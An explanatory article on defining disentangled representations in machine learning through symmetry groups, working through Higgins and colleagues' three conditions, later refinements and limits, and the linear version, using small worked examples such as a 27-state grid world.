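# Defining Disentangled Representations by Symmetry Groups

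## What does it mean to define disentanglement by symmetry?

In machine learning, a representation is the internal code that a model computes from an observation, usually a vector (a list of numbers). For example, a part of the model called the encoder might convert a photograph of a cup on a table from a million pixel values into ten numbers. The model then uses those ten numbers for whatever it does next, such as naming the object or planning how to pick it up.

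A disentangled representation keeps the separate ways in which the world can vary in separate parts of the code. Suppose ten numbers encode a scene with a cup in it. If the cup slides to the left, some of the numbers change, and if the light dims, others do. In an entangled code, either event would change all ten. The code would still contain the cup's position and the brightness, but recovering them would take more computation. Researchers worked with this idea for years without an exact definition. In December 2018, Higgins, Amos and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind proposed one in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, based on group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

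### What researchers hoped to gain

*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) makes the classic argument for disentangling. Light sources, shapes and materials together produce an image, and their effects overlap. For example, one object's shadow can fall across another and look like an edge where there is none. A representation that separated these causes should be much more robust than raw pixels.

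Bengio and colleagues also distinguished disentangled features from invariant ones. An invariant feature stays the same when something irrelevant changes, so it discards information. For example, a network that labels a cup correctly wherever it stands may not retain the cup's position. This is harmless if the network only has to label objects, but a general-purpose representation has to be useful for many tasks, and nobody can say in advance which facts will be irrelevant. They therefore recommended separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

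Disentangled representations were supposed to have three benefits. People could interpret them, since each part would stand for one recognisable property. Different tasks could reuse them, each picking out the parts it needed. And learning would take less data, because a learner that can ignore eight numbers out of ten has less to learn. In *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Bengio thought that disentangling the factors would be "almost like pre-solving any possible task" that concerns the data. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022) explain in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* that symmetry can also reduce the data needed, because a model built to respect a mirror symmetry needs to learn only half of its problem, and every further symmetry reduces what remains.

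The evidence for these benefits is mixed. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 models across six methods and seven data sets, and found no sign that the better-disentangled ones needed fewer examples to learn a new task. Higgins and colleagues point to later experiments in which disentangled codes reduced the amount of data needed. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) still says that such codes have not been consistently shown to help with later tasks, while *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) lists practical gains in medical imaging, single-cell biology and autonomous driving.

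A negative result here is hard to interpret, though. Locatello and colleagues scored their models with several competing measures of disentanglement, each based on a slightly different view of what the word means. If a high score brings no benefit, disentanglement may be useless or the score may measure the wrong property, and we can't tell which without an agreed definition.

### Why the old definition was not one

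Disentanglement was usually defined as having one latent per generative factor. A latent is one of the numbers in the code, and a generative factor is one of the underlying quantities that produced the data. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) wrote that single latents should respond to changes in single factors and change relatively little when other factors change. That paper came from the same laboratory as the new proposal, eight months earlier.

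This formula works well enough on a toy data set. In dSprites, a popular example, a program draws small white shapes on a black background from a given position, size, rotation and shape, and these settings are the factors. A photograph of a street comes with no list of settings, so the formula doesn't specify what its "underlying factors" are. In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio conceded that the answer "is not obvious" and tentatively suggested that they might be the things one can control separately.

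Whether a representation counts as disentangled can depend on which factors are used to describe the data. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes a model of moving images whose latents looked badly entangled, with a disentanglement score of about 0.38, when the researchers described velocity by its horizontal and vertical components. Describing velocity by direction and speed would have raised the score to about 0.81 for the same model and data. Neither description is correct in general, since an animal steering itself plausibly chooses a direction and a speed, whereas grid coordinates suit a map. Most methods avoid the issue by taking the factors as known in advance, including, by its own account, the method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025).

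Even if everyone agreed on the factors, the formula doesn't specify whether a factor may occupy several numbers. Colour can be one number (a hue) or three (amounts of red, green and blue), and it would be odd to call the three-number version entangled just because it is longer. The formula also doesn't specify whether the axes are unique. Left–right and near–far distances describe a cup's position on a table, but two diagonal distances describe it equally well. Research groups settled these questions differently, so their scores disagreed.

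In November 2018, weeks before the DeepMind proposal, Locatello and colleagues proved that learning disentangled codes from unlabelled data is impossible in general without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. For any two or more independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many alternative sets that thoroughly mix the original factors yet generate exactly the same observations, so a learner cannot tell from the observations alone which set is right.

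### Starting from transformations

Higgins and colleagues start from the transformations the world can undergo, rather than the quantities it is made of. They look especially at transformations that change some properties and leave the rest alone. For example, sliding a cup changes its position but not its colour, while repainting it changes only its colour. A "factor" is then whatever one independent family of transformations changes.

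This resolves the two smaller puzzles, because the part of the code that corresponds to a family of transformations may have as many dimensions as it needs, and its axes may point in any direction. The larger puzzle becomes how to specify the transformations and sort them into families. Higgins and colleagues assume that a useful sorting is already available, and practical work makes the same assumption. For example, *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025), which takes its idea of disentanglement from the 2018 paper, uses a penalty to discourage each action from altering certain coordinates of the code, and a mapping specifies those coordinates. Still, questions about transformations are easier to investigate than questions about hidden quantities, because an agent that can push, turn and repaint things can try the transformations out.

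Physics inspired the use of symmetry to define disentanglement. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves something about an object unchanged. For example, an apple is still an apple whether it is on a table or in a bag. The mathematician Emmy Noether connected symmetries with conservation laws. Conservation of energy corresponds to the laws of physics staying the same under shifts in time, conservation of momentum to their staying the same under shifts in space, and conservation of angular momentum to their staying the same under rotations. Symmetry also helped physicists predict new particles. Murray Gell-Mann arranged the known subatomic particles by their symmetries, noticed a gap in the pattern, and in 1962 predicted the particle that would fill it, the Ω⁻, which experimenters found two years later. Higgins and colleagues conclude from this history that physics gained a great deal when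 it turned from studying objects to studying transformations, and they hope for a similar gain in machine learning.

This argument from physics is only an analogy. In Noether's theorem, the conservation law is deduced from the invariance of a precise mathematical quantity that also determines the laws of motion. There is no comparable theorem for the cup example, where what stays unchanged is the cup's identity. But the definition doesn't depend on the physics, so readers who find the comparison strained can ignore it.

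Within machine learning, *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups* (Cohen and Welling, 2014) is a closer precedent. It asked when part of a data vector counts as a separate component. When an image is rotated about its centre, every pixel value may change, and each new value depends on several old ones, so no single pixel is an independent component. After a suitable change of coordinates, however, the vector splits into blocks, and every rotation transforms each block without mixing it with the others. Blocks that cannot be split further are the elementary components. Cohen and Welling call this Weyl's principle and note that physicists use it to identify elementary particles. They trained a model based on this principle on pairs of image patches, each pair related by an unknown transformation. The model covered only transformations whose order makes no difference,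 such as rotations in the plane.

Cohen and Welling's next paper, *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* (2014), dealt with solid objects rotating in three dimensions, where the order of rotations matters. It also explained why transformations might be a better foundation than statistics. Researchers had usually looked for latents that were statistically independent. Cohen and Welling regard independence as a proxy for something deeper, because it depends on how often things appear in the data. For example, photographs show far more upright faces than upside-down ones, which affects the statistics of a collection of photographs but not how rotation changes a face.

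Higgins and colleagues name these two papers as the work closest to their own. Cohen and Welling took a group of transformations and divided the vector space on which it acts, whereas the 2018 definition divides the group into independent subgroups and then requires the code to divide into matching parts. Its basic form also drops the condition that transformations must act on the code as matrices.

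### A world with 27 states

The 2018 paper explains its ideas with a toy world, and a small version of it is enough to introduce all the group theory the definition uses. A single object sits on a 3 × 3 grid. It can step left, right, up or down, or change colour by moving one place round a circle of three hues. The edges of the grid wrap round, so an object that steps off the right-hand side reappears on the left. If we number the columns, rows and hues 0, 1 and 2, each state of the world is a triple (x, y, c) of column, row and hue, and there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states.

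A *group* is a set of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a member of the set. The set must include the transformation that does nothing, and every member must have an inverse in the set that undoes it. (The formal definition also requires that, when three are combined in sequence, the result is the same whichever neighbouring pair is combined first.) In the grid world, each member is an instruction (i, j, k) to move i steps right and j steps up, and to advance the hue by k. Each of i, j and k is 0, 1 or 2, so the group G has 27 members. The inverse of one step right is two steps right, because three steps right return the object to where it started.

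The *action* of a group is the rule for where each transformation sends each state. Here (i, j, k) sends (x, y, c) to (x + i, y + j, c + k), with 3 counting as 0, 4 as 1, and so on. The notation g·w means the result of applying g to the state w. A rule is an action if the do-nothing transformation leaves every state in place, and if applying h and then g has the same effect as applying their combination. A group is distinct from its action, since the same 27 transformations can act on states of the world, on pictures of those states, or on vectors inside a model.

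The *orbit* of a state is the set of all states that the group can take it to. In the grid world, the group can take any state to all 27 states, so there is a single orbit. With horizontal steps alone, a state's orbit contains only the three positions in its row, with its hue unchanged.

The *stabiliser* of a state is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged. For each of the 27 states, this set contains only the transformation that does nothing. A camera that does not register hue would produce only nine different pictures of the world. The three transformations that change at most the hue leave each picture unchanged, so a picture's stabiliser has three members. When a group is finite, the size of a state's or picture's orbit times the size of its stabiliser equals the size of the group. The group here has 27 members, which is 27 × 1 for the states and 9 × 3 for the pictures.

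Two transformations *commute* if their order makes no difference. Every pair of transformations in this world commutes. For example, stepping right and then changing the hue gives the same state as changing the hue and then stepping right. In contrast, flipping a square sheet left to right does not commute with giving it a quarter turn clockwise. If the sheet has a mark in its top right corner, flipping and then turning brings the mark back to the top right, while turning and then flipping moves it to the bottom left.

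A group is a *direct product* of subgroups (smaller groups inside it) if every member can be written in exactly one way as a combination of one member from each subgroup, and members of different subgroups commute. The grid world's group is the direct product G = Gₓ × G_y × G_c of horizontal steps, vertical steps and hue changes, each with three members. Members of the same subgroup need not commute with each other. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with three tables, each holding a cube and a pyramid. The result of two reshufflings of the cubes can depend on their order, but reshuffling the cubes always commutes with reshuffling the pyramids, so together they form a direct product. Each of the eight symmetries of a square is also a combination, in exactly one way, of one of four rotations with a flip or no flip, but these do not form a direct product because flips and quarter turns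 do not commute.

The last idea, *equivariance*, connects the world with the code. Write b for the process that turns a state into a picture, h for the encoder that turns the picture into a code, and f = h∘b for the whole journey from state to code. Then f is equivariant if

f(g·w) = g·f(w)

for every transformation g and every state w, with G acting on states on the left-hand side and on codes on the right. Transforming and then encoding has to give the same code as encoding and then transforming. Suppose the encoder recovers the three numbers (x, y, c) from the picture, and a step right acts on codes by adding 1 to the first number, with the usual wrapping. Start from the state (2, 0, 1). Stepping right takes the object round to (0, 0, 1), and the encoder outputs (0, 0, 1). Encoding first gives (2, 0, 1), and adding 1 to the first number gives (0, 0, 1) again. An invariant map, by contrast,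 satisfies f(g·w) = f(w): it would give all 27 states one and the same code.

Equivariance is not enough to make a code disentangled. Consider an encoder that outputs (x + c, y, c), again with wrapping. It loses no information, and it is equivariant under a suitable rule for transforming the codes. But if the three numbers are the parts of the code, a change of hue alters two parts at once, and the first part changes with both horizontal steps and hue. The code (x, y, c) has no such overlap. The definition by Higgins and colleagues is meant to capture this difference, and it is relative to a stated division of the world's symmetry group into independent subgroups. In plain words, a representation is disentangled with respect to that division if the code transforms in step with the world and splits into parts such that each subgroup changes only its own part.

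## What are the three conditions, and what does each demand?

W is the set of world states, O is the set of observations (such as pictures), and Z is the set of codes. As before, the process b maps W to O, the encoder h maps O to Z, and their composition f = h∘b maps W to Z. A group G of transformations acts on W, and its decomposition into a direct product G = G₁ × … × Gₙ is chosen beforehand. Higgins and colleagues call the representation disentangled with respect to that decomposition if three conditions hold.

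1. G acts on the codes. That is, some rule assigns a code g·z to every transformation g and code z. As with the action on states, doing nothing changes no code, and g·(g′·z) = (gg′)·z.
2. The map f is equivariant: f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every transformation g and state w.
3. The codes split into parts, Z = Z₁ × … × Zₙ, and each subgroup moves only its own part: (g₁, …, gₙ)·(z₁, …, zₙ) = (g₁·z₁, …, gₙ·zₙ).

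In the third formula, each gᵢ acts only on zᵢ. If every gᵢ except g₁ is the do-nothing transformation, only z₁ can change.

The first condition rules out almost nothing by itself, because an action can leave every code unchanged under every transformation. The second condition makes it restrictive by tying the action on codes to what happens in the world. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) therefore treat the first two conditions as a pair in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*. A representation that meets both reflects the world's symmetries, and the third condition requires it to be disentangled as well.

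The first two conditions can hold without the third, in practice as well as in theory. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues worked with a disc that moves left, right, up and down on a plane whose edges wrap round. They trained an encoder together with one matrix for each move, to predict how that move would change the code. When they left the matrices unrestricted, the predictions were good, but the code still mixed horizontal with vertical position. The code separated the two only when the researchers built the separation into the matrices.

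### Checking the grid

Take the 27-state grid world again, with its wrapping sums and the encoder that recovers column, row and hue, so that f(x, y, c) = (x, y, c). For codes (p, q, r), use the rule

(i, j, k)·(p, q, r) = (p + i, q + j, r + k).

This is an action, because adding (0, 0, 0) changes nothing, and adding two triples one after the other is the same as adding their sum. It makes f equivariant, because f(g·w) and g·f(w) both equal (x + i, y + j, c + k). The third condition also holds, because the new first number depends only on p and i, the second only on q and j, and the third only on r and k.

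The entangled code (x + c, y, c) meets the first two conditions with a different rule:

(i, j, k)·(p, q, r) = (p + i + k, q + j, r + k).

If the three numbers are the three parts, the third condition fails, because k appears in the first part.

Higgins and colleagues also checked a trained network against their conditions. They trained CCI-VAE, a model that learns to compress pictures into a few numbers and rebuild the pictures from them, on images of a larger grid world of this kind. The learned code was close to (λₓx, λ_y y, λ_c c) for some constants λ, so each number was roughly proportional to one property. A step right then adds λₓ to the first number. Enough steps right bring the object back to where it started, but repeatedly adding λₓ never brings the number back to its starting value. Adding λₓ is therefore not an action of this group, and they acknowledge that the code had lost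 the group's cyclical nature. A rule that jumps from the last value back to the first would fix this, but training did not produce one.

### When an action on the codes exists

The group's action on world states is given, but its action on codes has to be found. If every code comes from exactly one state, we can go back from the code to its state, transform the state, and encode the result, so g·z = f(g·f⁻¹(z)). If different states always get different codes but some codes in Z never occur, this method works for those that do occur. Higgins and colleagues say the others don't matter. For example, if codes are points in three-dimensional space, the grid world uses only 27 of them, and the action can leave every other point where it is.

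The difficulty comes when two states share a code. Suppose that f(w₁) = f(w₂). Equivariance then gives

f(g·w₁) = g·f(w₁) = g·f(w₂) = f(g·w₂).

So states with equal codes must still have equal codes after every transformation. This requirement is also sufficient. If it holds, g·f(w) = f(g·w) defines the rule unambiguously, and the rule respects composition because the action on states does.

Leaving hue aside, an encoder that maps each position (x, y) to its larger coordinate, max(x, y), violates it. The positions (0, 2) and (2, 1) share the code 2. One step right takes them to (1, 2) and (0, 1), whose codes are 2 and 1. A rule for "one step right" would have to send the code 2 to both 2 and 1, so no such rule exists, and the first two conditions cannot both hold.

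If the world has a single orbit, meaning the group can take any state to any other, an equivariant code must assign each value it uses to the same number of states. This is because each g maps the states with code z one-to-one onto the states with code g·z. The code max(x, y) fails this test because it assigns 0 to one position, 1 to three and 2 to five.

### Encoders that keep too little

An encoder can share codes among states and still pass. The extreme case is the constant encoder, which gives every state the same code z₀. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved that it is disentangled with respect to every decomposition of every group. The proof is short:

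- Let every transformation leave every code alone, which is an action.
- Then f(g·w) = z₀ = g·z₀ = g·f(w), so f is equivariant.
- Split Z in any way at all. No subgroup moves any part, so no subgroup moves a part belonging to another.

The third condition allows each subgroup to move its own part but does not require it to. The proof also holds for the stricter linear version of the definition, because the identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged.

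An encoder that discards only the row also meets the three conditions. Let f(x, y, c) = (x, 0, c). Two states with the same code differ at most in their rows. This stays true after any transformation, so an action on the codes exists. Vertical steps leave the code unchanged, horizontal steps change only x, and hue changes affect only c.

This is different from the failure of max(x, y), which keeps some information about both coordinates, but whose value before a transformation doesn't determine its value after. In the grid world, the third condition means that a transformation (i, j, k) leaves a code unchanged only if i, j and k each leave their own part unchanged. Each of the three subgroups has three members, so its only subgroups are itself and the one containing only the do-nothing transformation. A passing code therefore records each of the three properties completely or not at all,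 which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities, from the full code to the constant one. A 4 × 4 grid would allow more. For example, the code could record only whether the column is even or odd, because one step right always switches between the two.

### The fourth condition and what observations must reveal

Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri (2026) add a fourth condition in *Disentangled Representation Learning through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery*: the encoder h must be *injective*, meaning it gives different observations different codes. They say the original definition assumed this without stating it, because otherwise any constant map would qualify. The 2018 paper supports their reading. In it, Higgins and colleagues wrote that a disentangled representation should capture information about all the factors and that their definition agrees, but none of the three conditions guarantees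 this.

The new condition excludes the constant encoder. It also excludes the encoder that discards the row, as long as the pictures show the row. But it applies to h, not f, so it cannot restore information missing from the observations. For example, the earlier camera does not register hue, so even an injective h must give the same code to states that differ only in hue.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues proved a theorem about how much the observations may leave out. They call two states *interaction equivalent* if they produce the same observation now and also after every transformation:

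b(g·w₁) = b(g·w₂) for every g in G.

The agent cannot distinguish interaction-equivalent states by any experiment with these transformations. The theorem states that a representation can meet all four conditions only if any two states with the same observation are interaction equivalent. The proof resembles the argument about max(x, y). Suppose w₁ and w₂ look the same now but would look different after g. They have the same code now, so by equivariance they have the same code after g. But their observations then differ, so an injective encoder gives them different codes, which is a contradiction.

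This is no obstacle for the hue-blind camera, because two states that differ only in hue look alike whatever the agent does. We can merge them and work with a world of nine states. But a hidden object can be an obstacle. Suppose that hue is visible but a screen covers the middle column of the grid, so that all nine states with x = 1 produce the same picture, an empty grid with a screen. One step right brings the object out from behind the screen and reveals its row and hue. These nine states are therefore not interaction equivalent, and no encoder meets all four conditions.

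Dropping the fourth condition does not help much. The nine hidden states share a picture, so they share a code, and by equivariance they must still share a code after one step right. All states in the right-hand column therefore share a code, and the same is true of the left-hand column. The most informative code that meets the three original conditions records only the column, omitting the row and hue of every state even though the screen covers only a third of them.

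Dang-Nhu and colleagues call the theorem a strong limitation because it requires the agent to constantly observe every feature it is to disentangle. They add that the limitation applies to every method that aims at this definition, even if the method's inventors don't list full observability among their assumptions. The requirement is also to be expected if the code must predict the future, since nobody can predict the next picture from the present picture and the next move if the present picture is ambiguous about something that affects the next one.

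### Can an agent look behind the screen?

Higgins and colleagues grant that different states may produce the same observation because one object hides another, and that this "can be a problem" in theory. They reply that *active sensing* can solve it in practice, because an agent that can move can collect the missing information. They cite Soatto (2011), who argues in *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information* that passively gathered images cannot in general undo the effects of occlusion, but an observer who controls the camera can walk around the obstacle. The observer can also move closer to something too small to make out, and can counter noise by taking more images and averaging them. Soatto claims this for only some of the effects that destroy information, and the passage of time is one of the exceptions.

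The reply works if we change what counts as an observation. In the world with the screen, the agent could look, take one step right, look again, and step back. The two pictures together always determine the state, because the object is never behind the screen both times. An encoder that receives both pictures can therefore meet all four conditions.

An encoder that receives one picture at a time still cannot recover the hidden row, however mobile the agent is. The row matters because a move could expose it. If no move could, states that differ only in that row would be interaction equivalent, and the code could ignore it. For this reason, Dang-Nhu and colleagues note that their notion of equivalence does not cover occlusion. The active-sensing reply therefore works for an agent that remembers what it has seen. To apply the definition to such an agent, we have to let O contain short histories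 instead of single images.

When the observations reveal the state, the definition doesn't need the set W, because the group can act directly on pictures. Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022) state it this way in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*. They assume that b is injective and that the action on states is *regular*, which means that for any two states exactly one transformation takes the first to the second. They expect this to hold in most practical cases if the group is described suitably. Under a regular action, the only transformation that leaves a given state unchanged is the identity, which does nothing to any state. Without regularity, the definition can fail even when the observations fully reveal the state.

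### A group can split when the world does not

In a world where two switches both toggle one lamp, there are two states, on and off. Each switch gives a subgroup with two members, "leave it" and "flick it". The two switches commute, and every combined instruction is one choice from each, so the group is a direct product with four members.

In a disentangled code (z₁, z₂), the first switch may change only z₁ and the second only z₂. If the lamp is on and both switches are flicked, the lamp is on again, so the code must be the same as before. By the third condition, the first switch must have left z₁ unchanged and the second must have left z₂ unchanged. Flicking the first switch alone therefore changes neither part of the code, even though it turns the lamp off. So "on" and "off" have the same code in every disentangled code, whatever its dimension and however complicated the action.

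A state's stabiliser is the set of transformations that leave the state unchanged. In general, if f is injective and the three conditions hold, every state's stabiliser is a product S₁ × … × Sₙ, where each Sᵢ is a subgroup of Gᵢ.

- By the third condition, (g₁, …, gₙ) leaves the code (z₁, …, zₙ) unchanged exactly when each gᵢ leaves zᵢ unchanged. So the stabiliser of the code is the product S₁ × … × Sₙ, where Sᵢ contains the members of Gᵢ that leave zᵢ unchanged.
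- A state and its code have the same stabiliser. If g·w = w, then g·f(w) = f(g·w) = f(w). Conversely, if g·f(w) = f(w), then f(g·w) = f(w), and g·w = w because f is injective.

If transformations from different subgroups together leave a state unchanged, each must leave it unchanged by itself. The lamp violates this because the stabiliser of "on" contains "flick neither" and "flick both", but not "flick the first".

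It is enough to check one state in each orbit. *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers* (2023) reviews the standard fact that if a group element h (not the encoder) takes the state x to the state y, then their stabilisers are related by G_y = hGₓh⁻¹. So if Gₓ is a product of subgroups, G_y is too.

The principle imposes no requirement on a world in which only the do-nothing transformation leaves any state unchanged, as in the 27-state grid. *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers* calls such actions *free*, the standard term. Every regular action is free, so the problem does not arise for Tonnaer and colleagues.

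The converse also holds for a world with a single orbit, as long as Z is just a set. Suppose the stabiliser of some starting state is a product S₁ × … × Sₙ. Some (g₁, …, gₙ) takes the starting state to any given state. Let the i-th part of that state's code be gᵢ, counting two members of Gᵢ as the same if they differ only by a member of Sᵢ acting first. This code is injective and meets all three conditions.

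One could answer that the lamp example describes the group badly. Flicking both switches never does anything, so the second switch is redundant and a single toggle would be a better description. But there are also cases in which every transformation except the do-nothing one changes some state. One example is a row of three cups, coloured red, green and blue. One subgroup shuffles the places, for example by swapping the left and middle cups. The other exchanges colours, for example by repainting the red cup green and the green cup red. Shuffling and repainting commute, and each subgroup has six members, so together they form a direct product with 36 members.

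If the cups start in the order red, green, blue, swapping the left and middle cups gives green, red, blue, and exchanging red with green then restores the original order. For every shuffle, some repainting undoes its visible effect in this way. The argument about the lamp therefore applies to each shuffle. Since the shuffle and the repainting together leave the code unchanged, the shuffle alone must leave it unchanged. Shuffles alone can produce all six arrangements, so all six have the same code. The constant code is the only disentangled one, even though every arrangement is fully visible. Full observability is therefore necessary for an informative code but not sufficient.

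If a code loses no information, the states of the world within each orbit must themselves form a product on which each subgroup changes one component. In the 2018 paper, Higgins and colleagues find it natural to assume that the states split into components, but they say that their argument requires only the group to split.

### What counts as splitting the codes

The third condition requires only that some splitting of Z exists. If Z is just a set, with no coordinates and no way to add codes, this requirement is very weak.

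If a world's states are lists (w₁, …, wₙ) and each subgroup changes only its own entry, any injective encoder can meet all the conditions. Every code that occurs comes from exactly one state, so we can define the i-th part of a code as the entry wᵢ of its state. Each subgroup then changes only its own part. For example, we could number the 27 states of the grid world from 0 to 26 in random order and use that number as the code. A lookup table would give the column, row and hue for each number, and those would be the parts. The entangled code (x + c, y, c) also meets the conditions if we define its first part as the first number minus the third.

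So for bare sets, the definition does not distinguish entangled codes from disentangled ones in such a world. To distinguish them, we have to restrict how Z may be split. When the codes are vectors, Higgins and colleagues write Z as a *direct sum*, Z = Z₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Zₙ. Each part is a subspace (a line or plane through the origin, or a higher-dimensional equivalent), and every vector in Z is the sum of one vector from each subspace in exactly one way. They use the direct sum even when the transformations do not act on the codes as matrices.

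This rules out lookup tables. In the grid world, only horizontal steps may change the component of the code in the first subspace, so that component depends only on x. The same goes for the other two, and the code must have the form

f(x, y, c) = p(x) + q(y) + r(c),

where p, q and r take values in the three subspaces. Two things follow that we can check. Moving the object from one column to another must shift the code by the same vector whatever the row and hue, and similarly for changes of row and of hue. And the shifts that belong to different subgroups must lie in independent directions. In this world, a code that passes both checks does split as required.

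The wrapped code (x + c, y, c) fails the first check. When c = 0, moving from column 0 to column 1 raises the first number from 0 to 1. When c = 2, the same move lowers it from 2 to 0. If we use the ordinary sum instead, so that x + c runs from 0 to 4, the move always adds 1 and the code passes. Its subspaces are the lines through (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The last is slanted because a change of hue alters two numbers.

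Higgins and colleagues accept slanted subspaces, since they do not require the parts to line up with the coordinates. Dang-Nhu and colleagues also accept them in their definition, but their method looks for parts made of whole coordinates, because under most accounts of disentanglement each number in the code should carry information about at most one factor. The table compares the three readings for five injective codes. The last is a "one-hot" code, a list of 27 numbers with a 1 in the position assigned to the current state and 0 everywhere else.

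| Code for the state (x, y, c) | Z is a bare set | Parts are subspaces | Parts are sets of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y, c) | passes | passes | passes |
| (x + c, y, c), ordinary sum | passes | passes | fails |
| (x + c, y, c), wrapped sum | passes | fails | fails |
| the single number 9x + 3y + c | passes | fails | fails |
| one-hot code | passes | fails | fails |

The single number 9x + 3y + c passes the check on shifts, since changing the column by one always changes it by the same amount, but it fails because all its shifts lie along the same line. The one-hot code has plenty of dimensions but fails the check on shifts, because the same horizontal step changes different entries in different rows.

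Even the strictest reading doesn't specify where the code stores facts that no transformation in G can change. Suppose that the object in the grid world is either a cup or a pyramid, and nothing in the group turns one into the other. The world then has two orbits of 27 states. An encoder could use the numbers 0, 1 and 2 for the columns of a cup and 3, 4 and 5 for those of a pyramid. A step right would cycle through the first three numbers or the last three, and the code would meet all four conditions, although its "column" part also records the shape. Tonnaer and colleagues worked with image collections of this kind, which show many different objects, each turning about a vertical axis. They treated object identity as variation outside the group and measured the disentanglement of rotation for one object at a time. To give shape its own part of the code, the designer must either include transformations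 that change shape in the group or reserve a part that no transformation changes.

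## What changes when the symmetries must act linearly?

The basic definition lets a transformation move the codes by any rule, even a lookup table. Higgins and colleagues also proposed a stricter version, in which each transformation must multiply the code by a matrix. Matrix multiplication is *linear*, which means that multiplying the sum of two vectors gives the same result as multiplying each one and then adding, and that doubling a vector doubles its result. The zero vector therefore always stays where it is.

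Requiring linearity also constrains codes that never occur. The basic definition let the action leave those codes unchanged, but a matrix applies the same formula to every vector, so it can't make exceptions for them. However, linearity lets us use the well-developed theory of how groups can act through matrices, which provides a simple test for disentanglement.

### Matrix representations and their pieces

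A *matrix representation* of a group assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each member g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). The do-nothing transformation then gets the identity matrix. For example, in the 3 × 3 grid's horizontal subgroup, we can assign rotations of a plane by 0°, 120° and 240° to no step, one step right and two steps right. One step followed by two steps brings the object back to its starting column, just as 120° plus 240° is a full turn. We could also assign the identity matrix to all three members, which gives the *trivial* representation.

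A *direct sum* combines two matrix representations by placing their matrices as blocks on the diagonal of a larger matrix, with zeros everywhere else. For example, suppose each horizontal step rotates the first two numbers of a four-number code by 120°, and each vertical step rotates the last two by the same angle. A move of i steps right and j steps up then has a 4 × 4 matrix with diagonal blocks Rⁱ and Rʲ, where R is the 2 × 2 matrix for a 120° rotation.

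A *tensor product* makes two representations act on the same numbers. The tensor product of matrices A and B replaces each entry a of A with the block aB. For 1 × 1 matrices, this is ordinary multiplication. Multiplying a complex number by ω = e^(2πi/3) turns it a third of the way round the origin, so ω³ = 1. If i steps right multiply by ωⁱ and j steps up multiply by ωʲ, the tensor product multiplies by ωⁱ⁺ʲ, so both kinds of step turn the same complex number.

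An *irreducible piece* is a nonzero subspace that every matrix in the representation maps to itself, and that contains no smaller nonzero subspace with the same property. For example, the matrices that cycle the three entries of a vector (a, b, c) map two subspaces to themselves: the line through (1, 1, 1) and the plane of vectors whose entries sum to zero. Cycling the entries by one place rotates the plane by 120°, which maps no line through the origin to itself, so the plane is irreducible over the real numbers. Over the complex numbers, it splits into two lines, and the same cycle multiplies one by ω and the other by ω², where ω = e^(2πi/3).

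Every matrix representation of a finite group splits into irreducible pieces, and Higgins and colleagues note that the list of pieces is the same up to a change of basis. When all members of the group commute, every piece is one-dimensional over the complex numbers, as Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) recall in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. The pieces can be larger when some members do not commute.

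### The linear definition and its test

A representation is linearly disentangled with respect to G = G₁ × … × Gₙ if it meets the three conditions and every transformation acts on the codes as a matrix. The matrix for (g₁, …, gₙ) is then a direct sum, with one block for each subgroup:

ρ(g₁, …, gₙ)(z₁, …, zₙ) = (ρ₁(g₁)z₁, …, ρₙ(gₙ)zₙ).

We can test whether a linear action is disentangled by splitting the space of codes into irreducible pieces. The action is disentangled exactly when, in each piece, at most one subgroup acts non-trivially.

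To see why, suppose the action is disentangled. Each part Zᵢ splits into irreducible pieces, and only Gᵢ can move them. Conversely, if each piece is moved by at most one subgroup, we can let Z₁ be the direct sum of the pieces that G₁ moves, Z₂ the direct sum of those that G₂ moves, and so on. A piece that no subgroup moves can go into any part.

Higgins and colleagues phrase the test in terms of tensor products. They use a standard theorem that each irreducible piece of G₁ × G₂ is the tensor product of a piece of G₁ and a piece of G₂. The code is disentangled if, in each product, at most one of the two is non-trivial. The theorem requires complex numbers, which they don't mention. With real numbers only, the four-dimensional tensor product of two 120° rotations splits into a plane that turns with i + j and another that turns with i − j, so it is not irreducible. The test works with either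 kind of number.

### Why linearity was wanted

An agent that plans needs a *transition model*, which predicts the next code from the current code and an action. Higgins and colleagues wanted the symmetries to act linearly mainly because they expected an agent to learn this model much more efficiently if every action were a matrix.

An agent can have much less to learn when the symmetries act linearly. Suppose a grid has ten columns and two numbers of the code record the column. If a step right is an arbitrary rule, the agent has to learn its result for each of the ten columns. If the step is a 2 × 2 matrix, the agent has to learn only four numbers, and it can work them out from two observed steps, provided the codes of the two starting columns do not lie on one line through the origin. It can then predict a move of seven steps by taking the seventh power of the matrix, and undo a step with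 the inverse.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues found that their learned matrices were very close to rotations, but not exactly. When they multiplied many of them together, the errors accumulated and the determinant drifted from 1, eventually falling to zero. This made predictions over many steps useless.

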